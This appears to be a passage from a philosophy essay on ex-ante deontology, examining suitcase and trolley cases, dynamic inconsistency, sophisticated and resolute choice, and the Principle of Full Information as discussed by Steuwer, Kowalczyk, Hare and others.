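She prefers the supervaluationist reading, on which an option has to come out better under every admissible set of designators. To test this, one can take the smallest gain, or the largest loss, that the option brings anyone in each possible state of the world, and average these figures by probability. If the average is negative, some set of designators contains a loser. When everyone is sure to share the same fate, the smallest gain is everyone's gain and the principle works as before. But in every state, pushing the suitcase kills someone who would otherwise have lived, so that option fails the test.

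This repair is coherent, but the principle no longer covers most of the cases that made it attractive. The rescuer in the flooding mine no longer has to open the sluice, because the miner in the chamber that floods might have survived the wait. The principle doesn't favor Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 either, since the unluckiest child almost certainly dies. An ex-ante deontologist who accepts the repair would no longer have a reason to push in Opaque Footbridge.

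The repair may even rule out choices that affect only one person. In another of Mahtani's cases, Martha can have a certain 4 or a gamble that gives her 9 if a coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble is better for Martha in expectation and makes no difference to Neil. But it lowers the expected welfare of the person who is Neil if the coin landed heads and Martha if it landed tails from 9.5 to 7.5, so it fails the test. This case is easily handled by leaving Neil out, because nothing the agent does can affect him. No similar answer is available for the suitcases, because the push affects everyone there.

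### Before and after the suitcases are full

Kowalczyk says he is relatively untroubled by Mahtani's puzzle because he expects it to have a solution like that of a similar puzzle in the logic of knowledge, though he does not work one out. He also notes that the puzzle does not threaten a version of ex ante Pareto that uses objective chances instead of credences. This version can still support pushing in a modified Opaque Footbridge, but not in the original, where someone has already reshuffled the suitcases and Anna's chance of being on the footbridge is therefore either 0 or 1. The push improves everyone's chances only if the agent has to commit to it before chance settles who is where.

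Steuwer bases a theory on this difference, objective ex ante contractualism. He counts only the complaints of people who can be picked out by a rigid designator, and discounts each complaint by the chance of harm. Philosophers usually call a designator rigid if it picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. Mahtani shows that rigidity in this sense does not help as long as prospects depend on credences. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" are both rigid names for one man, but a reader unsure whether Orwell was Blair will consider possibilities in which they are two people. Steuwer considers only the possible outcomes of the action, which all share the same past. "The Californian with the gene" picks out the same person in all of them, but "the Californian whom the ball will hit" does not. So on his view, the government must sacrifice Bob's leg in Dust but may spare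 it in Wheel and Guns.

He defends this with three speeches that the president might give. In the first, the president apologizes to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, who is going to die. In the second, the president apologizes to the Californian with the gene, "whoever he or she may be". Steuwer sees no moral difference between these, because both address one person, and knowing that person's name doesn't give them any more reason to complain. In the third, the president apologizes to whoever the wheel will turn out to kill, but before the spin that is nobody in particular. Suppose the government sacrifices Bob's leg to avoid spinning the wheel. If he asks for whose sake he lost it, there is no answer, and there never will be. This is a real difficulty for Otsuka's verdict, though Bob would presumably get little comfort from the answer in Dust, where somebody lives because of his sacrifice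 but nobody can say who.

Steuwer's other argument compares doomed victims, whose harm was already certain when the agent acted, with luckless ones, who had a real chance of escape. The philosopher John Broome observed that people who lose a lottery have less to complain about if they once had a real chance of winning. Steuwer applies this to a version of the Pacific air base case in which all the pilots take off after the draw, but nobody knows which planes carry a full bomb load and too little fuel to return. As far as anyone can tell, each pilot has a 50% risk of death, instead of 75% on ordinary missions. Steuwer thinks this plan is as objectionable as the original, because half the pilots are already doomed when the order comes.

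But those pilots could also have won, since the draw could have gone the other way. Steuwer needs Frick's decomposition test to exclude the plan, because only under that test does he have to judge the order to fly separately from the draw. Suppose instead that a randomizer on each plane has a 50% chance of emptying the fuel tank just after takeoff. Steuwer's view could then permit the order. The pilots would have the same knowledge and expected losses as before, and it is not obvious that a pilot should care whether chance settled his fate a minute before the order or a minute after.

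Steuwer does not discuss the suitcases, but his view applies to them. When they are already full, "the person on the footbridge" is a rigid designator, and that person can complain that being pushed means certain death. The people on the track have an equally grave complaint against waiting. The case is therefore the same as Transparent Footbridge, whether or not anyone can see inside the suitcases. In *One-by-One*, Steuwer says that people plausibly have a stronger complaint against intentional harm than against the same harm as a side effect, so he can forbid the push in both cases. He could also let the doctor treat the ten coma patients, but only by weighing nine lives against one, since the drug is not in the healthy patient's interest.

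Suppose the suitcases are empty and a chance device is about to fill them. Before it does, the agent must decide whether to set the lever to move by itself, and nobody can stop it afterward. Setting the lever lowers everyone's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and there is no hidden person for whom this is false, so Steuwer's view favors setting it. If the agent instead had to push by hand after the suitcases were full, the decomposition test would forbid the push.

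### Genes, coins and ten roulette balls

On Steuwer's view, whether a vaccine is justified depends partly on why it kills. If fatal reactions come from random mutations, no child is already doomed when the authorities vaccinate, but some are if the reactions come from genes the children already have. In Frick's example, Vaccine 2 is therefore acceptable if its failures are random, but as hard to justify as Vaccine 3 if they are genetic, even if no test could tell the children apart. Steuwer accepts this result and says we often have some idea which mechanism is at work. When we don't, the right policy for a million children still depends on a biological fact that none of them can use.

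Determinism raises a more basic problem. If earlier events settle everything that happens, the ball in Wheel was always going to hit a particular person, and Wheel differs from Dust only in its mechanism. Steuwer replies that chances exist at some levels of description and not at others. A coin might land heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is slightly greater. An agent can choose to flip the coin but can't choose the force that precisely, and at the level of people and coins nothing settles how it will land.

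This allows for chance in a deterministic world, but it makes the treatment of genes harder to explain. The agent can observe neither a person's genes nor the exact force on a coin, yet Steuwer treats the genes as settling who will die and the force as leaving it open. He could reply that genes are lasting features of a person, so people with different genes really are in different situations before the agent acts. That seems right for genes, but many causes of accidents will fall somewhere between the two cases.

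Steuwer's view also keeps some of the preference for identified victims that critics dislike in ex ante contractualism. If the roulette wheel drops ten balls instead of one, each Californian's chance of death is still only one in four million, and Steuwer would still spare Bob's leg. He supports this with the example of a vaccine that would spare every Californian a two-month limp but kill about ten of them. An American's lifetime risk of being struck by lightning is about 22 times as high as the risk from the vaccine. Most people would use the vaccine. Most would also save Bob's leg rather than prevent the limps, and would save ten lives rather than the leg. These three preferences form a cycle, so at least one must be rejected, and Steuwer rejects the last.

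If a typical Californian would accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to keep a leg, Bob's complaint would remain the strongest until the wheel dropped 40,000 balls. Steuwer allows that so many victims can override what contractualism requires, in the same way that many deontologists would break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe, but he does not say where the threshold lies.

In other cases Steuwer's view favors the statistical victim. Suppose a rescuer can head north and certainly save one person, or head south and toss a coin to decide which of two others to save. Each southerner loses a 50% chance of survival if the rescuer goes north. Steuwer lets complaints add up when they are close enough in strength to the complaint on the other side, so the southerners' complaints together match the northerner's. The southerners can also object that going north distributes the chances more unequally,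 so his view favors going south.

### Deciding as if fully informed

Mahtani's puzzle is about what ex ante Pareto means. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that the principle is false in some cases, because agents who follow it do what they already know they would reject if they knew more.

In their main case, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both the same one of two medicines. The egalitarian medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight. The risky medicine leaves one boy with full sight and the other with severely impaired sight, and each boy is equally likely to be the one with full sight. Full sight has a value of 1, considerable impairment 0.8 and severe impairment 0.65.

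| | If the risky medicine favors Adam | If it favors Bill | Expected value for each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favors the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa rightly cares about equality as well as welfare. Their argument goes as follows.

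1. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would favor Adam, she should choose the egalitarian one, because Bill would otherwise do worse for the sake of someone better off.
2. If she knew that it would favor Bill, she should choose the egalitarian one for Adam's sake.
3. She knows that one of these is the case.
4. If someone knows that they would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, they should rank them that way now.
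5. So Teresa should choose the egalitarian medicine.

The fourth step is their Principle of Full Information, which they support by imagining a guardian for each boy. Uninformed guardians would both ask for the risky medicine, but a guardian's job is to find out what is really good for the child. Guardians who knew the facts would disagree, and Teresa can work this out without knowing which one would object.

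The principle does not apply when only Adam needs treatment. An informed Teresa would then choose the risky medicine in one state and the egalitarian one in the other, so she cannot tell in advance which choice she would endorse. For this reason, the argument does not count against one-person ex ante Pareto, and an ex post contractualist might treat Clara differently from a million children.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also discuss the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The task force judged that the expected harms for each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. But women with undiagnosed cancer would gain a great deal from screening. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the task force should consider what is actually in each woman's interest, as well as her prospects given limited information. Steuwer can agree, because the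 women with cancer are already a definite group, even if nobody knows who belongs to it.

Their cases involve no killing, but an ex-post deontologist can use the same principle in Opaque Footbridge. An informed agent must not push, whether Anna, Ben or Cora is on the footbridge, so an agent who doesn't know which of them is there should not push either. The principle also counts against Setiya's view, which permits a push that the agent knows would be forbidden on full information. But a permissivist can use it to argue for pushing, because an informed permissivist would push in all three states. The principle extends a verdict from the transparent case to the opaque one but doesn't help us choose the verdict.

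Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that an unequal outcome may be less unfair if the loser had an equal chance of winning. If so, an informed Teresa should take this chance into account when comparing outcomes, and she might prefer the risky medicine after all. Similarly, an ex-ante deontologist could say that killing Anna by an act that gave her the best available prospect is a different outcome from killing her knowingly. This would reconcile the push with the principle. But it makes the agent's ignorance part of the outcome, and if that is always allowed, hardly any choice will violate the principle.

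Steuwer replies in *One-by-One* that the argument depends on there being facts for the agent to know. If a chance process will settle which boy the medicine favors, even a fully informed guardian could not know before the treatment which choice was better for Adam. The appeal to guardians then loses its force, since the uninformed guardians are not missing any facts. But a weaker argument survives, because Teresa still knows that either possible result of the risky medicine is worse, by her standards, than the result of the egalitarian medicine. To resist this argument too, one has to deny that she should judge the medicines by their results alone, and hold that giving both boys a better chance matters in itself.

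Another reply applies even when the facts are settled. In a remark that Kowalczyk quotes in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, Hare says that agents in cases like Opaque Footbridge can sensibly resist the judgments of their better-informed selves. His argument for doing what is expectedly best for everybody, which he directs against egalitarian theories as well as constraints, starts from dealings with one person at a time. Considering Adam alone or Bill alone, an informed Teresa would not give the same verdict in every state. She would do so only when considering both boys at once, and by Hare's reasoning this should not make Teresa withhold from each boy what she could rightly give to either.

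His reply about the suitcase case is easiest to accept if one shares his view that the informed agent's reasons are incommensurable. The informed agent then has no preference for the uninformed agent to follow, so the Principle of Full Information does not apply. An ex-ante deontologist, however, holds that the informed agent knows pushing would be wrong, whoever is on the footbridge. Someone who pushes anyway has to explain why an act can be right when learning one more fact, whatever it turned out to be, would make it wrong.

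## The slow trolley: learning who will die before the choice is final

Ex-ante deontology is easy to accept in Opaque Footbridge if nobody can look inside the suitcases until the trolley has passed. In Kowalczyk's version the trolley is slower, so the agent learns who is on the footbridge while there is still time to stop.

### Starting and stopping

In Kowalczyk's Case One, it is 12:00 and nobody knows who is in which suitcase, but A, B and C will all have peeked out by 13:00. The trolley will roll under the footbridge at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so the agent can topple the footbridge suitcase only by pushing continuously from 12:00 until the trolley arrives. If the agent stops at 13:00, the person on the footbridge will see the agent, realize they were nearly killed to stop the trolley, and suffer a mild trauma. The agent can also walk away at 12:00 and let the trolley continue.

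```
12:00
  ┌── walk away ── two die, the third is unharmed
□
  └── start ── ○ ── 13:00: A, B or C appears (1/3 each) ── □

│
              one dies, two live ──────── keep pushing ────┤

│
              two die, the third has a trauma ──── stop ───┘
```

At 12:00, a completed push gives each person a 2/3 chance of survival and walking away gives each a 1/3 chance, so ex-ante deontology requires the agent to start pushing. By 13:00, one of the three has appeared on the footbridge. If it is A, completing the push will certainly kill A and save B and C. Pushing is no longer best for everyone, so the constraint applies again and the agent must stop. The same is true if B or C appears. The two people on the track die, as they would have if the agent had walked away, and the person on the footbridge has been badly frightened with no benefit to anyone.

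Decision theorists call this pattern dynamic inconsistency, because the agent abandons a plan they could have predicted they would abandon. Changing one's mind is often sensible after learning something relevant, as when a hiker turns back because a storm comes up. The agent at the lever is more like a hiker who sets out knowing that they will turn back whatever the weather.

The inconsistency also hurts someone. It violates what Kowalczyk calls sequential Pareto, the principle that one may not follow a course of action that is certain to end the same way as another available course except that someone is worse off. No matter who is on the footbridge, starting and then stopping ends the same way as walking away, except that it also causes a trauma. Walking away therefore dominates it in outcome as well as in prospect, and nobody could have hoped to gain from starting and then stopping.

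Kowalczyk thinks deontologists in particular should accept the principle here. In both courses of action the trolley keeps going and nobody is used to stop it, so the trauma is the only difference a deontologist might care about. Ex-ante deontologists are in an especially awkward position, since they allow killing in the opaque case only because they think one should act in everyone's interest where possible.

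### Planning around one's own refusal

The obvious remedy is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what they will do later and then picks the best option now, treating that prediction as fixed. In Case One, the agent knows that they will stop at 13:00 if they start. Each person has a 2/3 chance of death and a 1/3 chance of survival whether the agent starts or walks away, but starting leaves survivors with a mild trauma. Walking away is better for everyone, so a sophisticated ex-ante deontologist walks away and avoids the violation.

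Under this repair, two people die, although at noon all three would have asked for a push that killed only one. Kowalczyk does not dwell on this drawback. In Case One, the sophisticated ex-ante deontologist acts just like an ex-post deontologist, who would never have touched the lever.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* also points out that, at noon, an ex-ante deontologist has reason to make sure that they will keep pushing at 13:00. The view therefore seems to demand that people commit themselves in advance to acting immorally. The essay calls this implausible, but whether it is depends largely on how the agent makes the commitment. If the agent locks an irremovable motor onto the lever at noon, that is the only act to assess, and it gives everyone the best prospect. If the agent instead takes a pill that will make them ruthless by 13:00, they are arranging to do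 something that they will then be forbidden to do. Ex-ante deontologists can easily accept the motor, but the pill is harder for them because it is just as good for A, B and C.

Case Two removes the motor and the pill. The lever is well oiled, so a single push topples the suitcase, and the agent must stay until 13:00. The agent can push at 12:00 or wait and decide at 13:00, when everybody's face will be visible. Pushing at 12:00 rather than at 13:00 would make the two survivors listen to an extra hour of agonized screaming from the person who fell, leaving them mildly traumatized.

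| Course of action | Each person's prospect at 12:00 |
|---|---|
| Push at 12:00 | 1/3 chance of death, 2/3 chance of life with a mild trauma |
| Wait, then push at 13:00 | 1/3 chance of death, 2/3 chance of life unharmed |
| Wait, then do not push | 2/3 chance of death, 1/3 chance of life unharmed |

Waiting and then pushing is best for everyone. But the sophisticated agent knows that they would refuse to push a person they could see, so as far as they are concerned, waiting means that two people will die. Compared with that, the early push is better for everyone, and the agent pushes at 12:00. The person on the footbridge dies, as they would have after a push at 13:00, and the two survivors suffer for nothing. Sequential Pareto fails again. (Kowalczyk counts only the survivors' trauma, but the person who spends an hour screaming on the track presumably does worse from the early push too.)

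The agent may push early even when the trauma is severe. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the trauma lowers the value of each survivor's life by *t*. The early push is then worth 2(1 − *t*)/3 to each person, and waiting is worth 1/3, so the agent will push early whenever *t* is below 1/2. With *n* people, the threshold is (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). With six people, the agent would therefore inflict a loss of nearly four-fifths of the value of a life on each of five survivors, even though a push an hour later would have left all five unharmed.

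### Paying not to know

Pushing at noon keeps the agent from finding out who is on the footbridge and leaves the survivors worse off. Kowalczyk thinks this is irrational and immoral. He cites a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good as the classic treatment of the value of information. Good's basic result is that people who maximize expected value cannot expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose. Kowalczyk allows for exceptions where learning is risky because the evidence might make a real danger look unlikely, but seeing the faces at 13:00 would not mislead the agent about anything.

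Avoiding information can also be a way of being fair. A teacher might mark exams without seeing the names because the names could sway them into giving the wrong marks. An ex-ante deontologist cannot defend the early push this way, because they believe that refusing to push at 13:00 would be correct.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* argues that if an agent will see who is in the suitcase unless they poke out their own eyes, ex-ante deontology gives them a very strong reason to do so, even though it would benefit no one. This exaggerates the problem, since blinding themselves would let the agent push, which doubles everyone else's chance of survival. It would also be terrible for the agent, so if the agent counts as one of the people affected, it is not best for everyone and ex ante Pareto doesn't require it. A blindfold is a better example. In Case Two, an agent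 who wore one until after 13:15 could push at 13:00 without ever seeing who fell, and the survivors would have no extra hour of screaming. So on this view, whether the same push at the same moment is a duty or a wrong seems to depend on whether the agent is wearing a blindfold.

Frick's information requirement would rule out the blindfold, just as it rules out pushing with closed eyes. It might seem to rule out the early push as well, since the agent could find out who is where by waiting an hour. Kowalczyk replies that this information is not yet available at 12:00. He also describes a version in which the information doesn't exist yet. The agent can commit at 12:00 to pushing at 13:00 or leave the decision open. A chance device reshuffles the suitcases between those times, so at 12:00 nobody is yet "the person who will be on the footbridge".

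This version also raises the problem for Steuwer, whose view favors committing to the push before chance fills the positions. Suppose that committing mildly traumatizes the survivors. If Steuwer would refuse to push at 13:00, his view would still favor committing over leaving the decision open, and the survivors would again suffer for nothing.

Views about distribution run into similar difficulties. Ex-ante prioritarianism gives extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. In a single choice, it never recommends an option that gives everyone lower expected well-being than some alternative, but Gustafsson argues that it violates a sequential version of this requirement. Utilitarians don't have this problem. Their estimate of total welfare before some news arrives is the average of the estimates they might have afterward, so they can never be certain in advance that the news will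 reverse their preference. Ex-ante deontologists look at each person's prospect separately. Before the faces appear, pushing improves everyone's prospect, but afterward there is always one person whose prospect it worsens.

### Keeping to the plan

Under resolute choice, the agent carries out the plan that was best at noon, even if they would not choose it afresh at 13:00, rather than fitting the plan to the later refusal. On Kowalczyk's resolute version of ex-ante deontology, one should continue a course of action whose prospect is, or once was, best for everyone. Thomson's exception for groups who once shared a risk is a view of this kind.

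| Version of ex-ante deontology | Case One | Case Two |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for later choices | Starts, then stops: two die, one has a trauma | Waits, then refuses: two die |
| Sophisticated | Walks away: two die | Pushes at 12:00: one dies, two have a trauma |
| Resolute | Starts and keeps pushing: one dies | Waits, then pushes: one dies |

The resolute agent never causes a pointless trauma and has no reason to avoid information, because learning who will die will not change what they do. A permissivist would choose the same courses of action without needing to remember anything about noon.

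To get these results, the resolute agent has to reject what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls decision-tree separability, the principle that an option's status depends only on what the agent can still bring about. Imagine two footbridges side by side at 13:00, each with A visible on top and B and C below. On the left one the suitcases were closed at noon, and on the right one they were always open. The resolute ex-ante deontologist must push A off the left footbridge and must not push A off the right one, although the agent, the victim and the consequences are the same.

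Kowalczyk distinguishes two things such an agent could say to A: "I made a plan at noon, and I would be going back on it," and "If I didn't push, everyone's prospects would have been worse, given what we knew at noon." He uses the second, because killing A just to stick to one's own plan seems objectionably self-absorbed. But A can reasonably reply that it is no longer noon.

Kowalczyk's main example of this problem spans thirty years. In 2020 the agent faces a transparent footbridge case with A, B and C, having foreseen in 1990 that this would happen to these three people. If the agent also foresaw who would be in which suitcase, pushing was never in everyone's interest, and it is wrong. If the agent foresaw everything except the positions, pushing was in everyone's interest in 1990, so it is required in 2020. Surely whether A dies should not depend on the details of a thirty-year-old prediction.

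The distant past can matter morally, since a promise or debt from 1990 can still bind someone in 2020. But nobody relied on the prediction or even had to know about it, so it is harder to see why it should matter. A resolute deontologist might therefore count only moments at which the agent had a relevant choice, which would exclude 1990 and include noon in Case Two. But suppose that in 1990 the agent could have paid a small sum to install a device that would topple the footbridge suitcase in 2020, and decided to wait instead. The agent then had a relevant choice in 1990, so the view again makes A's life depend on what the agent knew thirty years earlier.

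This leads to Kowalczyk's worry about how far back to look. An hour seems reasonable and thirty years does not, but it is hard to find a principle that separates them. Thomson's condition that only people's knowledge of who the victim will be has changed limits what may happen in the meantime but sets no time limit.

A reader's comment on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* suggests a better limit. The reader imagines that a mad scientist has caught you and six friends and will randomly assign all seven roles in a trolley problem, including the person at the lever. You have some time to talk first, and the reader thinks the fair and obvious plan is for everyone to agree that whoever ends up at the lever will pull it. The earlier moment matters here because that is when everyone made the agreement. The agent can also tell the victim, "You would have pulled the lever too."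 But an agreement to be killed may not bind someone who later objects, as the survival lottery showed, and the strangers in Case Two never agreed to anything.

The remaining problem is the one most likely to worry deontologists. Many people become deontologists because they are sure that it is wrong to throw a bystander in front of a trolley to save two others. On the resolute view, they cannot be sure of this until they know the history of the case, because it may once have been in everyone's interest for the agent to do this now. Kowalczyk concludes that the view undermines the intuitions that led people to it. A resolute deontologist could reply that people who judge the footbridge case assume there is no such history, and most of them probably do. Still, few would say that their judgment depends on whether the man on the bridge once stood to gain from the policy.

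*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* goes further, arguing that everyone would benefit in expectation if someone committed today to killing whenever it would save more people, so resolute deontologists ought to commit themselves to becoming consequentialists. But a person who knows that they are unusually safe, and unusually useful for stopping a trolley or as an organ donor, would not benefit in expectation, and ex ante Pareto does not apply if there is even one such person. The argument still seems to work among people who know nothing special about their own risks.

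### An agent who has forgotten

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, which appeared in May 2026, adds an objection that is not in Kowalczyk's paper. An agent is about to push someone and can't remember whether they committed themselves to it earlier, when it would have been in everyone's interest. The victim's death will be painful if they did and painless if they didn't. A resolute agent is supposed to push only if they made the commitment, so the view requires a painful killing and forbids a painless one that would save the same people.

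The essay turns this into a principle called cross-modal Pareto. If one ought to perform an act in one possible situation, and an act in another possible situation is better for some people and worse for none, then one ought to perform the second act too.

The principle is false as worded. A doctor who has only a weak painkiller ought to give it to a patient in pain. Suppose instead that the doctor has a slightly better painkiller and a complete cure. Giving the better painkiller would leave the patient better off than the weak one did in the first situation, but the doctor ought to give the cure. So the principle can cover only situations in which the agent has matching alternatives.

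Even then, it conflicts with ordinary promises. Someone who has promised to drive a neighbor to the airport in an old, uncomfortable car ought to do it. If they had made no promise but owned a better car, the trip would have been nicer for the neighbor, but they would have been free to stay home. Anyone who thinks promises create duties already believes that the past can make the worse of two similar acts obligatory.

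The objection therefore succeeds only if an earlier advantage is unlike a promise, which seems right, since nobody promised A anything. The case also needs one more repair: the forgetful agent should be unsure whether the suitcases were ever closed. This is because the version of resolute choice that Kowalczyk discusses depends on whether the push was once in everyone's interest, not on whether the agent resolved to do it. With that change, the case vividly illustrates what is wrong with the resolute view, since A's plea not to be pushed would depend on proof that the suitcases had been open all morning.

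### "I would have refused"

Sophisticated ex-ante deontologists can resist Case Two without looking to the past. The early push violates sequential Pareto only if waiting and then pushing is an available course. But the agent would refuse to push at 13:00. If a course is available only to someone who would carry it through, waiting and then pushing is not available to a conscientious ex-ante deontologist, and the early push is the best thing the agent can do for everyone.

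Kowalczyk, who connects this objection with the decision theorist Teddy Seidenfeld, replies that the course of action is available because it is "blocked by no external obstacle". The agent will be standing at a working lever with nobody in the way. On this point he cites Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), which reconstructs Seidenfeld's argument about sequential choices.

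*Money-Pump Arguments* answers a similar objection about people with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An exploiter can offer such a person a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free. A defender of these preferences may say that the person could not ensure at the start that they would keep it for free, because they could not make their later self refuse the later trades. Gustafsson grants that paying may be the rational first step for someone with these preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, since they are the only reason the person could not avoid paying.

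The same answer works against the sophisticated ex-ante deontologist. Given that the agent will refuse at 13:00, pushing at noon may well be right, but the survivors can still complain about the refusal. They might say that the agent could have waited and spared them that hour. The agent can only answer, "I would have refused," which describes the agent's own moral view. If a surgeon chose a painful operation today because of a refusal to perform a painless one tomorrow, the patient would naturally ask why the surgeon would refuse.

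A deontologist might say that refusing to do wrong is not a failing, so sequential Pareto should compare only courses made up entirely of permissible acts. The early push would then not violate the principle. But with this restriction, hardly any moral view could violate it, because a view could always forbid some step in the better course. The objection also assumes that pushing at 13:00 is wrong, which resolute ex-ante deontologists deny when a push was best for everyone an hour earlier and the agent chose to wait so that nobody would suffer needlessly.

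### Is it the same outcome?

A stronger reply, based on what happens at 13:00, is that Sequential Pareto may not apply to Case Two. The principle applies to courses that end in the same way except for someone's loss. In Case One, starting and stopping ends just like walking away, apart from the trauma, and Kowalczyk argues that the two courses are alike in everything a deontologist might care about. This is much less obvious in Case Two. The early push kills someone the agent cannot identify, by an act that gives that person the best available prospect. The later push kills, say, A, who is looking at the agent and is certain to die if pushed. A deontologist may well care about that difference.

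Describing the outcomes more finely is not enough to settle the matter. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that without limits on redescription, people could excuse any sequence of choices by adding a detail to its result. The book proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This test does not help Kowalczyk much, because it is hard to see why rationality alone would require indifference between killing a known person against their interest and killing an unknown one as part of a gamble in everyone's favor.

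It matters whether the difference affects the victim. Perhaps it is worse to die at the hands of someone who has seen your face and heard you beg. If so, waiting is not better for everyone, and the early push is not dominated. But in Case Two the early push leaves the victim screaming for an hour, which seems much worse than a moment's eye contact. One could also change the example so that the person on the footbridge is asleep and dies instantly, while the survivors lie awake grieving for an extra hour. The early push would then not benefit the victim at all and would only make the death come sooner.

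The remaining defence of pushing early is that the later push would wrong A, while the early push would wrong nobody. This makes sophisticated ex-ante deontology consistent. However, the view was supposed to let people act for the sake of everyone involved, and in Case Two it is hard to say for whose sake the agent pushes early. A dies either way and gains nothing from the agent's ignorance, while B and C suffer so that A's death does not count as a wrong.

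### Hare and Setiya at one o'clock

Hare and Setiya both think that learning who will die changes what the agent should do less than the ex-ante deontologist does. In Case One, Hare's view requires the agent to start pushing and then permits them to stop, while Setiya's permits them to start and then requires them to stop. The agent can therefore avoid a pointless trauma by continuing to push on Hare's view, or by not starting at noon on Setiya's. But both views also permit starting and then stopping, and Kowalczyk thinks "that is bad enough". Ex-ante deontology that makes no allowance for later choices is even worse, because it requires the agent to start and then to stop.

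In Case Two, a sophisticated follower of Hare must predict what they will do at 13:00, when both options will be permissible. Steele thinks the critical issue in Seidenfeld's argument is how to model an agent's future choices between branches to which they are indifferent, and incommensurable options raise a similar question. Kowalczyk calculates that if the agent will toss a fair coin, waiting gives each person a 1/2 chance of survival. Pushing early gives each a 2/3 chance of surviving with a mild trauma, which is presumably better.

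More generally, if the agent will push at 13:00 with probability *q*, waiting gives each person a (1 + *q*)/3 chance of survival, and the early push is better for everyone when the harm from the trauma is less than (1 − *q*)/2. There is no reason to push early when *q* = 1, and when *q* = 0 the agent will accept as much harm to the survivors as a sophisticated ex-ante deontologist would. Hare's suggested tiebreaker is a policy of nonintervention, which makes *q* zero. He would do better with a policy of following through on whatever is, or was, best for everyone. His view already permits the push at 13:00, so this tiebreaker would never require anything he otherwise considers wrong. But a tiebreaker still leaves the worse course permissible, and if Hare made the policy a duty, his view would depend on the past in the same way as resolute ex-ante deontology.

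Kowalczyk accepts that Hare's appeal to incommensurable reasons might explain why an agent shouldn't defer to their better-informed self. But in Case Two, the agent goes further than not deferring requires, taking steps, to other people's detriment, to avoid becoming that better-informed self.

A sophisticated follower of Setiya would certainly refuse to push at 13:00, so their choice at noon resembles the one in Opaque Footbridge, and they may push early or wait. They are never required to avoid information, but they are allowed to, and the survivors may suffer as a result. Resolute versions of both views have the problem with the distant past. If pushing was once in everyone's interest, Hare's version requires it and Setiya's permits it. Otherwise, Hare's permits either choice and Setiya's forbids pushing.

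Setiya is nevertheless in the best position to deny that the two pushes have the same outcome. He holds that a theory of rights must partly be a theory of personal acquaintance, and on his view killing someone you have met differs from killing someone you have not. By 13:00 the agent has met A. But the agent in Case Two knows at noon that the meeting is an hour away. If acquaintance matters because it makes us respond properly to other people, it is strange that an agent may push a suitcase off a footbridge, and leave two people to listen to the screams, to avoid becoming acquainted with the person inside.

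## Two tracks and three buttons: helping one person at a time

Ex-post deontologists don't have these problems with timing, because opening the suitcases does not change their verdict. They do have to accept that in Opaque Footbridge they refuse an act that would double everyone's chance of survival. Many would accept this, since a constraint that never left anyone worse off would hardly be a constraint. But Hare and Kowalczyk think the refusal is harder to defend than it looks. They divide the push into separate acts, each of which helps one person and leaves everyone else as they were.

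### A second track with sand

Kowalczyk adapts a case of Hare's and calls it Two Opaque Tracks. Two tracks run side by side. On each, a runaway trolley is heading for two suitcases, and a third suitcase sits on a footbridge above. The suitcases around the first track hold A, B and C, and someone has just reshuffled them. The suitcases around the second track hold only sand.

The agent has three buttons. Button *a* moves A into the matching suitcase around the second track. If A is on the first footbridge, A goes to the second footbridge, and if A is on the first track, A goes to the same place on the second track. The agent does not see where A goes. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. Pressing any button also topples the suitcase off the second footbridge, and this stops the second trolley whether or not anyone is in the suitcase. Nothing falls from the first footbridge.

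Suppose the agent presses only *a*. If A was on the first track, A ends up on the second track, where a falling suitcase of sand stops the trolley. If A was on the first footbridge, and so would have been safe, A is now in the suitcase that falls. A's risk of death drops from 2/3 to 1/3. B and C stay where they were, so their risks don't change.

| Buttons pressed | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | What can happen |
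|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Two die |
| *a* | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | One dies (probability 2/3) or all three die (1/3) |
| *a* and *b* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Two die (2/3) or nobody dies (1/3) |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | One dies |

If the agent presses all three buttons, A, B and C end up around the second track as they were around the first. The person on the footbridge falls and saves the other two, as if the agent had pushed the lever in Opaque Footbridge. Each button lowers the average number of deaths by a third of a death, but pressing only one or two can have strange results. Pressing *a* alone may kill A while the first trolley kills B and C. Pressing *a* and *b* may save everyone, if C is on the first footbridge.

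The sand fills a gap in the attempt to extend Frick's argument about Clara to the footbridge. With the lever, A's odds improved because B or C might stop the trolley. Here A's odds depend only on button *a* and on where A was.

### From each person to the group

Hare thinks it is fine to do what is best in expectation for an individual, and that dealing with a group may consist of dealing with many individuals. This argument can be applied to the buttons.

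1. When a choice affects exactly one person, the agent should choose the option whose prospect is best for that person.
2. Each button affects one person and halves that person's risk of death, whatever happens with the other buttons.
3. So the agent should press each button.
4. So the agent should press all three.
5. Pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever.
6. So the agent should push the lever.

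The opening premise, one-person ex ante Pareto, is much weaker than ex ante Pareto because it doesn't apply to groups. Anyone who has agreed to a risky operation on a child has relied on something like this premise.

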